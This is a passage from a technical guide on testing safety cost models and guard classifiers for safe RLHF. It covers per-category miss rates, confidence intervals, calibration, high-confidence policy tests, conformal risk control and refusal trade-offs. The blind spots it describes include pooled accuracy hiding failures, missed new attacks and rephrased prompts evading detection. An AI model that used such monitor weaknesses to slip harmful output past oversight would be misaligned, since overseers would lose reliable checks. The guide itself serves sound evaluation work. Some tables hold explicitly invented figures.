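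Testers should count the prompts in each harm category as well as the labels, because the number of labels makes a category look better covered than it is. BeaverTails has about 20 labels per prompt, so 1,000 labels in a category could come from only 50 prompts. A cost model that scores one answer to a prompt wrongly will often score the others wrongly too.

One response can belong to several harm categories. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. Missing a single response about embezzlement could lower recall in both, so poor results in the two categories could have the same cause.

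### Pooled figures for cost models

Ji and colleagues report 95.62% accuracy for their cost model across all 14 harm categories combined, and Dai and colleagues also combine the categories in the figures for their three training rounds. A model can reach this overall accuracy and still fail completely on a small category. Ji and colleagues use a separate chart for categories that each make up less than 6% of the harmful data. About 57% of the responses in the smaller BeaverTails release are harmful, so each of these categories accounts for at most 3.4% of all responses. The cost model could have misclassified every response in any one of them without exceeding its overall error rate of 4.38%, although this is unlikely.

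*PKU-SafeRLHF* compares cost scores with people's safety grades and finds that a score of zero falls at the boundary between the grades for unsafe and safe responses. This comparison also pools all the harm categories, so if a cost model scored privacy violations 2 points too low and insults 2 points too high, the average curve could still look right.

The data and models needed to break down accuracy by harm category are public. BeaverTails records the category of each harmful response, and the Peking University group released its cost models. Anyone repeating the test would need prompts that the cost model was not trained on.

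### Category results for safety classifiers

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to imitate Llama Guard 3, a standalone safety classifier, and tested all the models on harmful prompts from a public benchmark. The table gives F1 by harm category for Llama Guard 3 and for DistilBERT, one of the imitators.

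| Category | Prompts | Llama Guard 3 8B | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 200 | 0.775 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 300 | 0.734 | 0.646 |
| Self-harm | 100 | 0.684 | 0.671 |
| Hate and defamation | 200 | 0.513 | 0.482 |
| Harmful advice | 76 | 0.416 | 0.309 |
| Sensitive information | 200 | 0.389 | 0.366 |
| Illicit acts | 100 | 0.384 | 0.323 |

These scores measure whether the classifier picks the right category, which is harder than detecting harm. A cost model gives a single score without a category, so the relevant figure is the share of examples in each category that it flags.

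The two differed widely in a medical study. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to sort 464 risky questions from patients into five categories, with "benign" as a sixth option.

| Category | Prompts | Named correctly | Called benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 98 | 71.4% | 1.0% |
| Misdiagnosis | 99 | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Unlicensed practice | 97 | 97.9% | 0.0% |
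| Health misinformation | 80 | 71.2% | 27.5% |
| Discrimination | 90 | 97.8% | 2.2% |

The classifier put harmful advice and misinformation in the correct category about equally often. It put much of the harmful advice in the wrong category but still recognised nearly all of it as risky, whereas it called 22 of the 80 misinformation prompts benign. Those prompts made up all but three of its misses, and the pooled miss rate was only 5.4%.

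The low miss rates elsewhere are less impressive than they look, because the classifier also flagged 45 of 100 harmless prompts. Those prompts came from XSTest, a general benchmark, so they don't give a false alarm rate for each medical category. Measuring those rates would require harmless questions on the same subjects, such as ordinary questions about vaccines.

Two classifiers can also have similar pooled accuracy but very different weaknesses. *Falcon* (Xue, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FalconEye, a classifier trained to judge conversations about images. On an outside dataset, FalconEye was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 75.1% for Llama Guard 3. FalconEye was more accurate on hacking and digital crime (91.1% against 62.1%) but less accurate on discriminatory depictions (50.0% against 90.0%). The percentages imply about 60 items per category, so gaps this large are unlikely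 to be chance. Llama Guard 3 reads only text, which may explain some of its failures, though not its lead on discriminatory depictions.

### Three causes of low accuracy

A category may have too few training examples, a vague definition, or harm that takes expertise to recognise. Each calls for a different remedy.

A category's rarity only partly explains how accurately a model classifies it. Self-harm was the rarest harmful category in the training data that da Cruz Filho and colleagues used, with about 1,300 of roughly 97,000 prompts, yet DistilBERT did better on it than on five categories that were more common. The training procedure helped by giving each category a weight equal to the square root of its ratio of negative to positive examples, up to a maximum of 12. For self-harm, that weight is about 8.6. When they removed the weights from a smaller network, its F1 on self-harm fell from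 0.573 to 0.196, a large drop, though from a single run. The safe RLHF loss has no category weights, so a cost model could reduce this loss substantially while learning little about a rare category.

Xue and colleagues also report that FalconEye reliably detected harm in two categories that were rare in their data, adult content and unlicensed advice. It labelled adult content with the correct category 59.3% of the time, the fourth-best result among 13 categories. Its worst result, 23.4%, was for unethical behaviour, one of the largest categories. That category covers almost anything morally wrong or socially irresponsible, even if legal, so its boundary is hard to learn no matter how many examples there are.

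Da Cruz Filho and colleagues favor the same explanation, vague definitions, for errors on harmful advice. They widened a standard category for medical, legal and financial advice to include any harm delivered as advice. Models then tended to label such prompts safe or classify them by the act the advice concerned. Models of very different sizes made these errors, which the researchers take as evidence that the category is at fault.

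That evidence is weaker than it sounds because the small models were trained on Llama Guard 3's labels and would miss the same harms at any size. Llama Guard 3 used its own list of hazards, not the wider definition, and the researchers later converted that list to their seven categories. The results do show that the model and the test used different definitions. The same mismatch arises when a developer tests a cost model under a new policy.

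Clearer categories can improve the labels. Ji and colleagues first asked annotators to judge overall safety, but the annotators disagreed about how much factual errors should count and about subjects such as gun control. After the team introduced the 14 categories, agreement in quality checks rose by about 15%.

The effect of expertise is harder to isolate. Xue and colleagues observe that recognising unlicensed advice often takes specialist knowledge, and GPT-4o named that category correctly only 41.0% of the time. But the category was also rare and borders on ordinary advice, so any of these three factors could have contributed. In the medical study, Claude Sonnet named 96.3% of the misinformation prompts correctly, which suggests that the definition was usable and the problem lay with GPT-4.1-mini. But a prompt such as "Do vaccines cause autism?" takes little expertise to recognise, so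 GPT-4.1-mini may have missed such prompts because they look like ordinary questions.

Human labels can also be wrong when recognizing the harm takes expertise. The BeaverTails annotation guide gives an example in which a user asks whether 4,000 mg of salt is safe to eat, and the answer is yes, if other intake is controlled. The guide labels this answer unsafe misinformation. But 4,000 mg is 4 grams, and the World Health Organization recommends that adults eat less than 5 grams of salt a day. The label may come from confusing salt with sodium. If a cost model learned this label, any test against the same annotators' labels would count its error as correct.

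| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | Annotators agree with one another, and recall rises as training examples are added | More examples, or more weight on the existing ones |
| Vague definition | Annotators disagree, and extra examples help little | A clearer definition, then new labels |
| Expertise needed | Annotators agree with one another, but specialists disagree with them | Labels from specialists |

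BeaverTails averages more than three labels per response, so researchers could already measure annotator agreement in each category. Checking the last row requires specialists, but a few dozen responses per category would be enough to find a serious problem.

### Intervals for small categories

Dividing a test set among 14 or 19 categories leaves few harmful responses in each. If the cost model misses 4 of 40, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. That range is the 95% Wilson interval,

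$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured miss rate, $n$ is the number of harmful responses and $z=1.96$. The more familiar formula, $\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for small samples. After no misses in ten responses, it gives a range of 0% to 0%.

| Misses | Harmful responses | Measured miss rate | 95% interval |
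|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 4 | 40 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
| 16 | 160 | 10% | 6% to 16% |
| 22 | 80 | 27.5% | 19% to 38% |

The last row shows GPT-4.1-mini's result on health misinformation. Its interval is far above the one for misdiagnosis, where no misses in 99 prompts give an upper limit of about 4%. The first row shows the problem with small quotas. Ji and colleagues compared language models on 140 prompts, ten per category, which is reasonable for an overall comparison but too few to judge any one category. The formula assumes a simple random sample of independent responses, so the interval has to be wider if the tester sampled by score band or took several answers to each prompt.

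Comparing many categories also makes the worst-scoring one look worse than it is. Suppose all 14 categories have a true miss rate of 10% and the tester has 40 harmful responses from each. The worst-scoring category will typically show seven or eight misses, or nearly 20%, by chance alone. Before acting on such a result, the tester should collect a new sample from that category and estimate its miss rate from the new labels only.

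Label errors also matter more in small samples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a company's report on its own prompt classifier, concludes that most of the classifier's apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmark labels. If two of the four misses in a sample of 40 turn out to be harmless, the miss rate falls from 10% to about 5%. But if the tester rechecks only the misses, the measured miss rate can only fall. The tester should also recheck some of the responses that were labelled harmless and that the model passed, because annotators may have overlooked harm in some of them.

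A fixed quota per category is a good way to spend a labelling budget, provided each category's results are kept separate. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people check 100 images from each of 15 harm categories, together with the requests and responses about them. The reviewers found 94.3% of the 4,500 items correct. If the remaining errors, about 257, were all in one category, 86% of its 300 items would be wrong.

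### Withholding a category from training

Per-category recall shows how well a cost model handles kinds of harm it has already seen. Withholding a whole category, as in the test of ensemble uncertainty, can also show how often the model would miss a new kind:

1. Choose a category and remove every training comparison in which either response carries its label. Remove closely related categories as well. Withholding white-collar crime reveals little if the training data still contains economic crime.
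2. Remove the harmless responses to the same prompts, so that the model can't learn the topic from them.
3. Train one cost model on what remains and another after removing the same number of comparisons at random. The second model shows how much accuracy falls simply because there is less data.
4. Test both on harmful responses from the withheld category and on harmless responses about the same subject, using prompts that neither model has seen.
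5. Compare the miss rates and false alarm rates of the two models on the same responses.

Suppose the model trained on randomly reduced data misses 8% of harmful responses about drugs, and the model trained without that category misses 35%. Detecting this harm then depends heavily on having examples of it in the training data, and the cost model could miss a new kind of harm at a similar rate. If both models miss about 8%, what the cost model learned from other categories carries over to drugs. A rise in false alarms on harmless drug questions would mean that the model reacts to the topic itself.

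Restoring the category's examples in stages can help identify the cause of low accuracy. If recall climbs steadily as the developer restores 100, 300 and then 1,000 examples, the category probably needs more data. If recall stops improving while it is still low, the problem is more likely the definition or the labels.

The test somewhat overestimates accuracy on unfamiliar harms because the cost model's underlying language model was pretrained on text about drugs, fraud and violence. A kind of harm that appeared after pretraining could be harder to recognise. Retraining for every category also takes a lot of compute, so developers might start with two or three categories that differ in vocabulary and type of harm.

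### Weighting misses by severity

Categories describe the kind of harm but not its severity, so a test can count a missed mild insult the same as a missed incitement to mass violence. *PKU-SafeRLHF* adds three severity levels. Minor harm can be put right without outside help, moderate harm requires the authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response.

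With a weight $v_i$ for the severity of response $i$, the severity-weighted miss rate is

$$\frac{\sum_i v_i\,y_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i\le 0]}{\sum_i v_i\,y_i}.$$

In this invented example, the cost model misses severe harm much more often than the rest.

| Severity | Harmful responses | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Moderate | 360 | 18 | 5% |
| Severe | 40 | 16 | 40% |

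The unweighted miss rate is 6.4%. Weights of 1, 3 and 9 raise it to 11.2%, and weights of 1, 10 and 100 raise it to 22.1%. Because the weights affect the result this much, developers should choose them before they see the results. Heavy weights also make the total depend on very few responses. With a weight of 100, the 40 severe responses make up nearly half the denominator, and their miss rate has an interval of 26% to 55%. The three separate rates should appear next to any weighted total.

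The definition of severity needs as much care as the weights. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, severe harm means harm on a large scale, so a response that helps someone kill one person counts as moderate. A developer who considers helping with one killing as bad as helping with a large financial fraud would need a different scale. Wang and colleagues use five risk levels, but they derive the levels for requests and responses from agreement among three automatic judges. Their scale measures how clearly a response is unsafe, so a trivial insult can receive a high risk level.

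Severity is also hard to recognise automatically. The moderation classifier in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, which is separate from the cost model, caught 94% of unsafe responses. It assigned the correct severity level to 47% of the minor ones, 85% of the moderate ones and 64% of the severe ones. It may have flagged many of the remaining severe responses at a lower level, so 64% is not its detection rate for severe responses. Human annotators should assign the severity levels for a severity-weighted test.

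### Merging categories when labels are scarce

When a category has few harmful responses, testers can merge it with others to get a usable estimate. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues combined 12 standard hazards into seven categories, partly because some hazards had too little public data. Xue and colleagues merged child abuse and animal abuse, the two categories scarce in BeaverTails, into an "abuse" category.

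A merged category can hide the same failures as a pooled total. Suppose a test has 170 harmful responses about animal abuse, of which the cost model misses 8, and 30 about child abuse, of which it misses 12. The merged miss rate is 10%, but the model misses 40% of the responses about child abuse. The "sexual content" category in the study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues combines explicit material, sexual crimes and child sexual abuse material. Its F1 of 0.734 doesn't show the accuracy on child sexual abuse material alone, which they rank at maximum severity.

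Finer categories make rare failures easier to find but need far more labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that coarse categories make rare failures hard to diagnose, and its own scheme has 2,940 subcategories. Collecting 40 harmful responses for each would take 117,600 labels even if every response labeled were harmful. Subcategories this fine are useful for describing individual misses and noticing clusters, but miss rates have to be measured over broader groups.

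A statistical compromise is to pull each small category's estimate toward the overall miss rate. With $m$ misses among $n$ harmful responses, an overall miss rate $\mu$ and a chosen strength $k$, the estimate is

$$\frac{m+k\mu}{n+k}.$$

With $k=20$ and an overall miss rate of 8%, the estimate for a category with 8 misses in 20 falls from 40% to 24%. This adjustment reduces the average error across many categories, because most extreme results in small samples are partly due to chance. But it also makes a category that really is bad look better, and the breakdown is meant to find such categories. The report should therefore keep the raw counts, and a high raw miss rate in a severe category is a reason to collect more labels even if the adjusted estimate looks acceptable.

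Combining categories into one cost during training can also hide harm in a single category. Ji and colleagues tried replacing the cost model with 14 classifiers, one per category, and used either their average or their highest probability as the cost. Under the average, a response that is certainly harmful in one category and harmless in the other 13 has a cost of only 0.07. GPT-4 judged the policy trained on the average less harmful than Alpaca-7B in 59.1% of comparisons, against 64.5% for the policy trained on the highest probability. The policy trained with the ordinary cost model reached 82.6%, but that model had also learned from rankings of harm, so the comparison doesn't show that a single score is better than separate ones.

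## Correcting the scores and deciding whether to trust the constraint

The right repair for a cost model depends on the kind of error a test finds. A model that ranks responses correctly but puts them on a bad scale needs only a new scale, while one that ranks harmful responses among the safest needs new labels and more training.

| Failure | Sign in the test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Scores imply 99% and 1% where the labels give 90% and 10% | Divide every score by a constant |
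| Shifted zero | People split evenly on responses that score −1.5, not 0 | Add a constant to every score, or move the limit |
| A zero that varies between prompts | The even split falls at different scores for different prompts | Retrain with harmful-or-harmless labels |
| Blind spot | Harmful responses score as low as plain refusals | Label more responses of that kind and retrain |
| Drift | The miss rate rises from checkpoint to checkpoint | Label the newest policy's responses and retrain |

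### What rescaling can repair

Temperature scaling divides every score by a number $T$, which the developer chooses to fit a set of human labels. With $T$ at about 2.1, a score that implied a 99% chance of harm now implies 90%, and one that implied 1% now implies 10%. A score of zero stays at zero, so temperature scaling cannot correct a misplaced zero point. Platt scaling can, because it replaces the score $C$ with $aC+b$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case with $b=0$. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits any step function that never decreases.

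Under an average-cost constraint, the first two methods only change the limit. Requiring the average of $C/T$ to stay below −3 is the same as requiring the average of $C$ to stay below $-3T$, which is −6 when $T=2$. If the limit is zero, temperature scaling changes nothing. Adding 1.5 to every score while keeping the limit at −3 is the same as lowering the limit on the original scores to −4.5. Neither method changes how responses rank by cost score, because adding a constant shifts every score equally and dividing by $T$ has the same effect as using a smaller multiplier $\lambda$.

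No increasing function can correct a wrong ranking. Suppose a harmful answer scores −4 and a harmless refusal scores −3. If $f$ is increasing, then $f(-4)<f(-3)$, so any threshold that flags the harmful answer also flags the refusal. A nondecreasing step function can at best make the two scores equal.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) saw this limit in phishing filters. They wanted to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails, using scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4. A threshold chosen on validation data flagged 4.0%, and neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression changed that figure. The model gave only 11 distinct scores, so the rescaled threshold fell between the same two scores each time. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of malicious emails caught from 93.8% to 87.5%.

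Better scores helped more, since averaging three runs of GPT-4o instead of using one let Bista and colleagues raise the share caught from 28.5% to 73.2% with about the same false alarm rate. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026), which studies when a simpler model can safely replace a complex one, reports a similar limit on the benefit of recalibration. Recalibrating its safety check cut the expected calibration error (ECE) to a third, but the check then approved slightly fewer replacements.

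### Results for safety classifiers

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections on their nine guard models. For temperature scaling, they fitted one temperature per model on XSTest and used it on every other dataset. Contextual calibration measures a model's bias by giving it a blank input. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the model's average prediction on a batch of unlabelled text. The table gives the average ECE when the models judge responses.

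| Classifier | Original | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% | 23.3% |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| HarmBench (Llama) | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% | 27.6% |
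| HarmBench (Mistral) | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| MD-Judge | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| WildGuard | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

Temperature scaling helped eight of the nine, by about 2 percentage points on average, and made the best-calibrated one worse. Contextual calibration helped only two. Fitting a temperature to each dataset might have worked better, but that requires labels, which a developer won't have for unfamiliar outputs either.

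Batch calibration would be especially risky for a cost model. It subtracts the log-odds of the average prediction from every score, which assumes that a batch is roughly balanced. If 2% of a policy's responses are harmful and the cost model predicts that rate correctly, the method adds 3.9 to every score. A harmless response that scored −3 then scores +0.9, which counts as harmful.

Retraining can improve calibration as a side effect. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to be robust to changes that preserve meaning, and this calibrated them as well as or better than temperature scaling did. Retraining can be limited to part of the network. Pandit and colleagues updated only the last six layers of their cost model and a new output layer. But retraining changes the scale of the model's scores, so any correction fitted to the old version has to be fitted again.

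### How high-confidence safe RLHF tests a policy

High-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) accepts a trained policy only if it passes a statistical test. Chittepu and colleagues divide the prompts into a training set and a test set of $m$ prompts. Training maximises reward under a pessimistic constraint,

$$\bar C+K s\le\tau,\qquad K=4\,\frac{t_{B-1}}{\sqrt B}+2\,\frac{t_{m-1}}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\bar C$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the cost scores, $\tau$ is the limit and $B$ is the batch size. For an allowed failure probability $\delta$ of 10%, $t_k$ is the value that a Student's t variable with $k$ degrees of freedom stays below 90% of the time. The pessimism is there because training checks the same prompts again and again, so a policy that only just meets the limit on them may exceed it on new ones.

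The standard deviation term also changes what training rewards. Differentiating the constraint shows that lowering a response's score stops helping once the score is more than $s/K$ below the mean, which is two standard deviations when $K=0.5$. This limits how much extremely low scores can offset high ones.

The finished policy then answers the test prompts once, and the developer computes an upper bound on its average cost:

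$$U=\bar C+t_{m-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

If $U\le\tau$, the policy passes. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model. An unsafe policy can pass only if the bound falls below the true average, which happens at most 10% of the time.

The training constraint is much stricter than the test. With a standard deviation of 3, batches of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, the mean score must be about 1.5 below the limit to satisfy the training constraint, but only 0.06 below it to pass the test. The formula for $U$ assumes that the sample mean follows a bell curve. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require that assumption, but it applies only to bounded scores. For scores between −15 and +15, it would require a margin of about 0.5.

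In 30 trials with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, every policy passed the test and none exceeded the limit on a larger held-out set. With zero failures in 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. But the test never had to reject a policy, so the trials show that pessimistic training worked and provide little evidence about how well the test works.

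Chittepu and colleagues also trained one 3-billion-parameter Llama policy at each of five limits. Ordinary safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but exceeded −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. On 100 new prompts, a GPT-4 model judged the HC-RLHF responses less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. If the two methods were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time.

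The guarantee covers the average learned cost on prompts like those tested, not harm as people judge it. The researchers warn that the guarantee can weaken if harmful prompts become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection. Because the cost model was trained only on comparisons, its zero point is arbitrary, and passing the test may depend on where that point fell.

The guarantee is also limited to a single attempt. If a developer trains ten policies that are just above the limit, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%.

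### Correcting the bound for the cost model's error

Suppose a test of 2,000 responses gives an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 3, and the limit is zero. The 95% upper bound is

$$-0.2+1.645\times\frac{3}{\sqrt{2000}}\approx-0.09,$$

and the policy passes. Now suppose human labels show that the scores are 0.15 too low on average. The corrected average is −0.05, the bound is about +0.06, and the policy fails. More unlabelled responses would narrow the interval but could not reveal the 0.15 error.

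This calculation treats the 0.15 as exact, although it comes from a sample too. Let $\hat b$ be the measured signed error, $s_e$ the standard deviation of the individual errors and $n_h$ the number of human-labelled responses. If these are separate from the $n$ responses that only the cost model scored, the bound becomes

$$\bar C-\hat b+1.645\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{s_e^2}{n_h}}.$$

With 400 labelled responses and $s_e=2$, the bound rises to about +0.15. The policy would need a measured average of −0.35 or lower to pass.

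Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies it for yes-or-no labels, which suit a limit on the share of harmful responses and remove the need for reference costs. The paper proves that, in large samples, the correction has a lower variance than the older Rogan–Gladen method, which calculates the harm rate from the share of responses flagged and the judge's error rates. When harm is rare, the older method is sensitive to small mistakes in those error rates. If a cost model flags 15.8% of responses and is right 86% of the time on both harmful and harmless ones, Rogan–Gladen gives a harm rate of 2.5%. Assuming a false alarm rate of 15% instead of 14% cuts the estimate to 1.1%.

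The correction can make the scores less accurate when labels are very scarce. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 labelled items, which is far too few for rare harm. Even a random sample large enough to correct the average may contain too few harmful responses to measure the share that the cost model misses, so that share needs its own estimate.

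### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that keeps an average loss below a target. Suppose a developer wants at most a 5% chance of missing a harmful response and has 200 labelled harmful responses. The rule adds one imaginary miss as a safety margin:

$$\frac{\text{misses}+1}{200+1}\le0.05.$$

The threshold can therefore miss at most nine of the 200. To set it, the developer sorts the 200 by cost score and flags anything that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest. This works even if the cost model is inaccurate, but if the model ranks harm badly, the threshold has to be very low and flags many harmless responses.

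*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for the guarantee. The labelled and future examples must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. The loss must also never rise as the threshold gets stricter. The miss rate meets the second condition, but the share of harmful responses among those that pass does not, because a stricter threshold may remove mostly harmless responses and so raise that share.

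*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to CVaR, the average over the worst cases. For each of many prompts, the language model writes several responses, and people rate them all. For each possible cut-off on the machine score, the method records the worst human rating among the responses that pass. It then computes an upper bound on the CVaR of these ratings and picks the loosest cut-off for which this bound, and the bound at every stricter cut-off, is under the target. In use, the system generates responses until one passes, or declines to answer. Unlike the bound in HC-RLHF, this one limits the human ratings themselves, however poor the machine scores are.

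The experiment used 10,000 prompts and a Llama 2 model, with toxicity as the harm. The method met its targets for the worst half, quarter and tenth of cases. However, an existing toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and the machine scores came from versions of it retrained on biased data. The system had to draw fewer responses when the two sets of scores agreed more closely. The guarantee for the recommended version holds only as the number of prompts grows large. Two versions that are more cautious have guarantees for finite samples but draw more responses.

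Changing the policy breaks exchangeability. A threshold of −4 may catch 95% of one policy's harmful responses, but further training can produce a policy whose harmful responses score −6 and are missed. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a paper on control systems, also states that a threshold from one policy's data is not directly valid for the next policy, and adds an offset to account for the difference between the two.

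Prinster and colleagues instead limit how far the policy can move from one with acceptable risk by capping how much more likely any response can become. With a cap of 3, a harmful response that appeared once in 1,000 answers can appear up to three times in 1,000, apart from a small rescaling. The method starts with the strictest cap and loosens it, reweighting the old labels to estimate the risk at each cap. It stops before the estimated risk exceeds the target.

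In a test on designing sequences with a small language model, a violation meant an infeasible sequence. Without the cap, more than 80% of samples became infeasible. The cap kept violations under control, and moderate limits even improved the designs slightly. The guarantee assumes the prompts don't change, and in practice the method approximates the weights. After a large policy change, few old labels carry much weight, so the method suits small steps better than a full round of training.

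### Weighing extra refusals

A developer can meet almost any safety target by refusing more, so the decision needs a price for refusals. If a missed harmful response is $H$ times as bad as a needless refusal, and the scores are calibrated, refusing is better whenever

$$C>-\ln H.$$

With $H=50$, the threshold is −3.9, or a 2% chance of harm.

In the earlier score-band example, the band just below zero held 4,500 of 100,000 outputs, about 90 of them harmful. Refusing the whole band would stop those 90 but also block 4,410 harmless outputs, or 49 for each harmful one. That is worthwhile only if letting a harmful output through is at least 49 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. Having people review the band would avoid most of the needless refusals, but at a minute per output it would take 75 hours.

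*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* provides evidence on overly strict penalties. Its method chooses the response with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost from several candidates. For a Llama model, calibration gave $\lambda=0.6$. Raising it to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and improved safety only marginally, as measured by the Peking University group's reward and cost models. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, changing $\lambda$ made little difference, even when it was raised from zero. The paper attributes this to the judge's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one overall judgment. Alternatively, the lower cost scores may not have reflected less harm. Only human labels could settle which explanation is right.

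The paper also warns that $\lambda$ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts. It suggests recalculating $\lambda$ on resampled prompts and using one of the higher values. That guards against an unlucky sample, but the resamples can't include any kind of prompt that was missing from the original set.

### A decision procedure

1. Before collecting labels, write down the limit for each measure, the price of a refusal and the number of policies the team may test. Set aside labels that nobody will use for choosing a checkpoint or fitting a correction. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest estimated risk favours underestimates, so the chosen one needs a fresh test.
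2. Check the ranking. If harmful responses score as low as refusals, retrain the cost model on new labels, return to the last checkpoint that passed and train again from there.
3. If the ranking is sound, fit a scale and a shift, weighting the labels to match the policy's own mix of responses. Then check the correction on the labels set aside.
4. Compute the corrected bound on the average cost and an upper limit on the share of responses that are harmful and pass.
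5. If only the average fails, tighten the margin by the measured underestimate plus its uncertainty, resume training and test again. Check refusals of harmless requests at the same time.
6. If most of the remaining harm is in one score band or topic, send those outputs to people while the retraining goes on.
7. Stop if human-rated harm rises while the average cost score falls, or if a retrained cost model still misses the same harm.

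A result meets its limit only if its whole confidence interval is within the limit. If the interval crosses the limit, the result is unclear, and the team should collect more labels before going on. Counting unclear results as passes would make smaller tests easier to pass, because they have wider intervals.

### A reporting template

This example fills in the template with invented results, some of them from earlier examples.

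| Measure | Limit set beforehand | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected average cost | At most 0 | −0.05 (upper bound +0.15) | Unclear |
| Harmful responses that pass, as a share of all responses | At most 0.1% | 0.09% (up to 0.24%) | Unclear |
| Miss rate on new attacks | At most 20% | 36 of 120, or 30% (23% to 39%) | Not met |
| Miss rate in the worst category | At most 25% | 4 of 40, or 10% (4% to 23%) | Met |
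| False alarm rate | At most 2% | 0.2% | Met |
| Rise in refusals of harmless requests | At most 2 points | 0.8 points (0.1 to 1.5) | Met |

This policy should not go further yet. Fixing the failure on new attacks requires labeling those attacks and retraining the cost model; tightening the margin would not work. The first two rows need more labels, mostly from the lowest score band, which contributes the most uncertainty about missed harm after the band just below zero.

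The report should also identify the exact versions of the policy and cost model, the source of the prompts and attacks, and the sampling weights. It should state how closely the annotators agreed and describe any correction to the scores, including the labels used to fit it. It should also list earlier policies that failed the same test, because one pass in ten attempts is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt.
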